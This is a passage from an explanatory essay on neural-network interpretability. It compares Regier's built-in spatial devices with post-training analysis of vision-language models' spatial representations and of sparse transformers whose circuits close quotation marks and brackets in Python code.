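Subtracting the average removes information about what the object is and leaves information about where it is. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two positions, and the activations for "dog" are (3, 5) on the left and (7, 5) on the right. The average is (5, 5), so the spatial IDs are (−2, 0) and (2, 0). If the activations for "cat" are (0, 8) and (4, 8), its spatial IDs are the same. Kang and colleagues averaged the IDs over many objects and found that they formed an approximate grid, with one direction for left and right and another for up and down.

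To test whether the models used these IDs, the researchers changed the IDs while the models answered questions about photographs. Giving an object the ID for the opposite side reversed a median of 64.6 per cent of the answers, while random changes of the same size reversed 29.5 per cent. The IDs affect the answers but do not completely control them.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues agree that the language model represents spatial order at particular objects, but find that this plays a secondary role. In their experiments, spatial information comes mainly from the vision encoder, which spreads it across the whole picture, including the background. Strengthening this signal everywhere corrected up to 55 per cent of the models' errors on photographs.

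The two accounts are partly compatible. When Kang and colleagues swapped activations between a picture and its mirror image, the image patches mattered in early layers and the object words only in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests that information moves from the patches to the words, but the accounts still differ on how much the second stage contributes. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) mentions a third account, in which the words of the question carry the relation.

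Cui, Yang and colleagues traced left and right back further still, to the numbers that tell the vision encoder which row and column each patch comes from. They left the picture alone and reversed only the column numbers:

w′ = W − 1 − w

Here w is a patch's column, counted from 0, and W is the number of columns. In a picture ten columns wide, a patch in column 2 is treated as if it were in column 7. For three models, treating patches this way produced the same answer as flipping the picture itself on 84.3 to 93.2 per cent of left-right questions.

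The questions had two possible answers, so disruption alone could have caused some of these changes. Shifting the columns by half the width of the picture also reversed most answers. Random rearrangements provide more convincing evidence. They changed answers more often when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they preserved it, by 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points. The models' answers therefore depend partly on the order of the objects in the column numbers.

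Designers supply those numbers, so even a vision-language model has some geometry built in. The numbers resemble the coordinates in Regier's network, but Regier's orientation device also specifies how to combine two objects' positions into an angle. Researchers have found where vision-language models encode each object's position, but do not agree on how the models turn two positions into a relation. Cui, Yang and colleagues did not try to find where the models do this.

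The remaining errors suggest a likely weak point. In most of them, a model gave the same relation regardless of which object the question was about, as if it had not distinguished the landmark from the trajector. Regier's network cannot confuse the two in this way because its input labels them.

The analysis also revealed a link that a designer would not have stated in advance. In one model, LLaVA, changing an object's spatial ID to move it upwards made both "above" and "in front" more likely. The model seems to use height in the picture to represent depth. Regier's devices could not have led to this discovery, since his films have no depth. Kang and colleagues found it by comparing the model's internal directions with a list of spatial relations that they already understood, so analysing a network after training still takes some theory of the domain.

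### Constraints without a theory of the task

A designer can make a network easier to interpret without knowing what it will have to compute. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by training transformers in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and zeroed the rest, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This is a much more drastic version of the gradual shrinking of weights that made Hinton's family-tree network easier to interpret.

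A neuron in such a network has only a few connections, so it cannot easily combine many unrelated signals. The constraint is not based on a theory of language or space. Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code, but they could have used the same method for other text.

They then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as many parts of the network as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level. The parts that remained formed the circuit for that task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely harmed performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

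In the clearest example, a circuit closes a string of text, which in Python must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other small components) and nine links. One neuron is active for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string is about to end, an attention mechanism uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the network produces.

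Another circuit chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested in another, two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. For example, if the threshold were 0.15, a simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens would average 0.1 and get one closing bracket, while a nested list with two in ten would average 0.2 and get two.

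This description predicts two mistakes. In a nested list of 40 tokens, the average is only 0.05, so the network should close the list with too few brackets. If an earlier comment adds two tokens to the simple list, one of them an unmatched bracket, the average rises to 2/12, or 0.17, so the network should use too many. Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the full network. Ordinary networks of similar ability also made mistakes when the list was longer. The description therefore meets the more demanding standard of analysability, which requires it to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

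Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both for training and for use. Making the models larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both ability and readability, but they struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. By contrast, built-in rotational symmetry reduced the computation needed to predict the movement of objects, because the task itself has that symmetry.

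Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce a single mark. They tested this on only two tasks, and the effect was weaker on the second.

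Later work examined the remaining weights one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of them have a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary networks.

### Coverage, certainty, labour and new inputs

Analysis after training can be applied to many more networks than constrained connectionism can. These include models that answer questions about photographs or write programs, tasks for which nobody has a theory as exact as Regier's geometry of angles and contact. But it usually explains only a small part of any one network. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and could describe one of them only roughly. Neuron descriptions cover much more of a network but reveal less about how its parts work together. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability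 team priorities update* reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand whole networks by breaking them into parts, and was concentrating on research likely to help with safety within 18 months.

Regier's devices offer more certainty because the formula for an angle holds for every pair of shapes, whereas a description of a neuron is a generalisation from the inputs someone has examined. Even in the circuit for quotation marks, only some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the text the model was trained on. This advantage applies only to the devices, since an analyst has to study Regier's trained layers in the same way as any others.

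Building a device into a network puts most of the human work before training, and each new domain needs its own theory. Analysing an unconstrained network moves the work to after training. Each of Gao and colleagues' three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, a rate that would be impractical for a large model with many thousands of circuits. The neuron descriptions take much less of people's time because AI agents write and test them. This weakens one of the older arguments for constrained connectionism, that people do not have time to interpret hidden units.

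New inputs are the hardest test for either approach. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers originally wanted to explain how a model might behave in situations outside its training data, including harmful behaviour that nobody had anticipated. A description that fits familiar text may not be enough for this. The researchers could work out when the bracket circuit would fail because their description included its calculation, an average over all the preceding text. They could not have predicted either mistake from a label such as "detects nested lists". The calculations in Regier's devices are known from the start, so an analyst can tell before training that the network will miss any distinction the devices do not measure.
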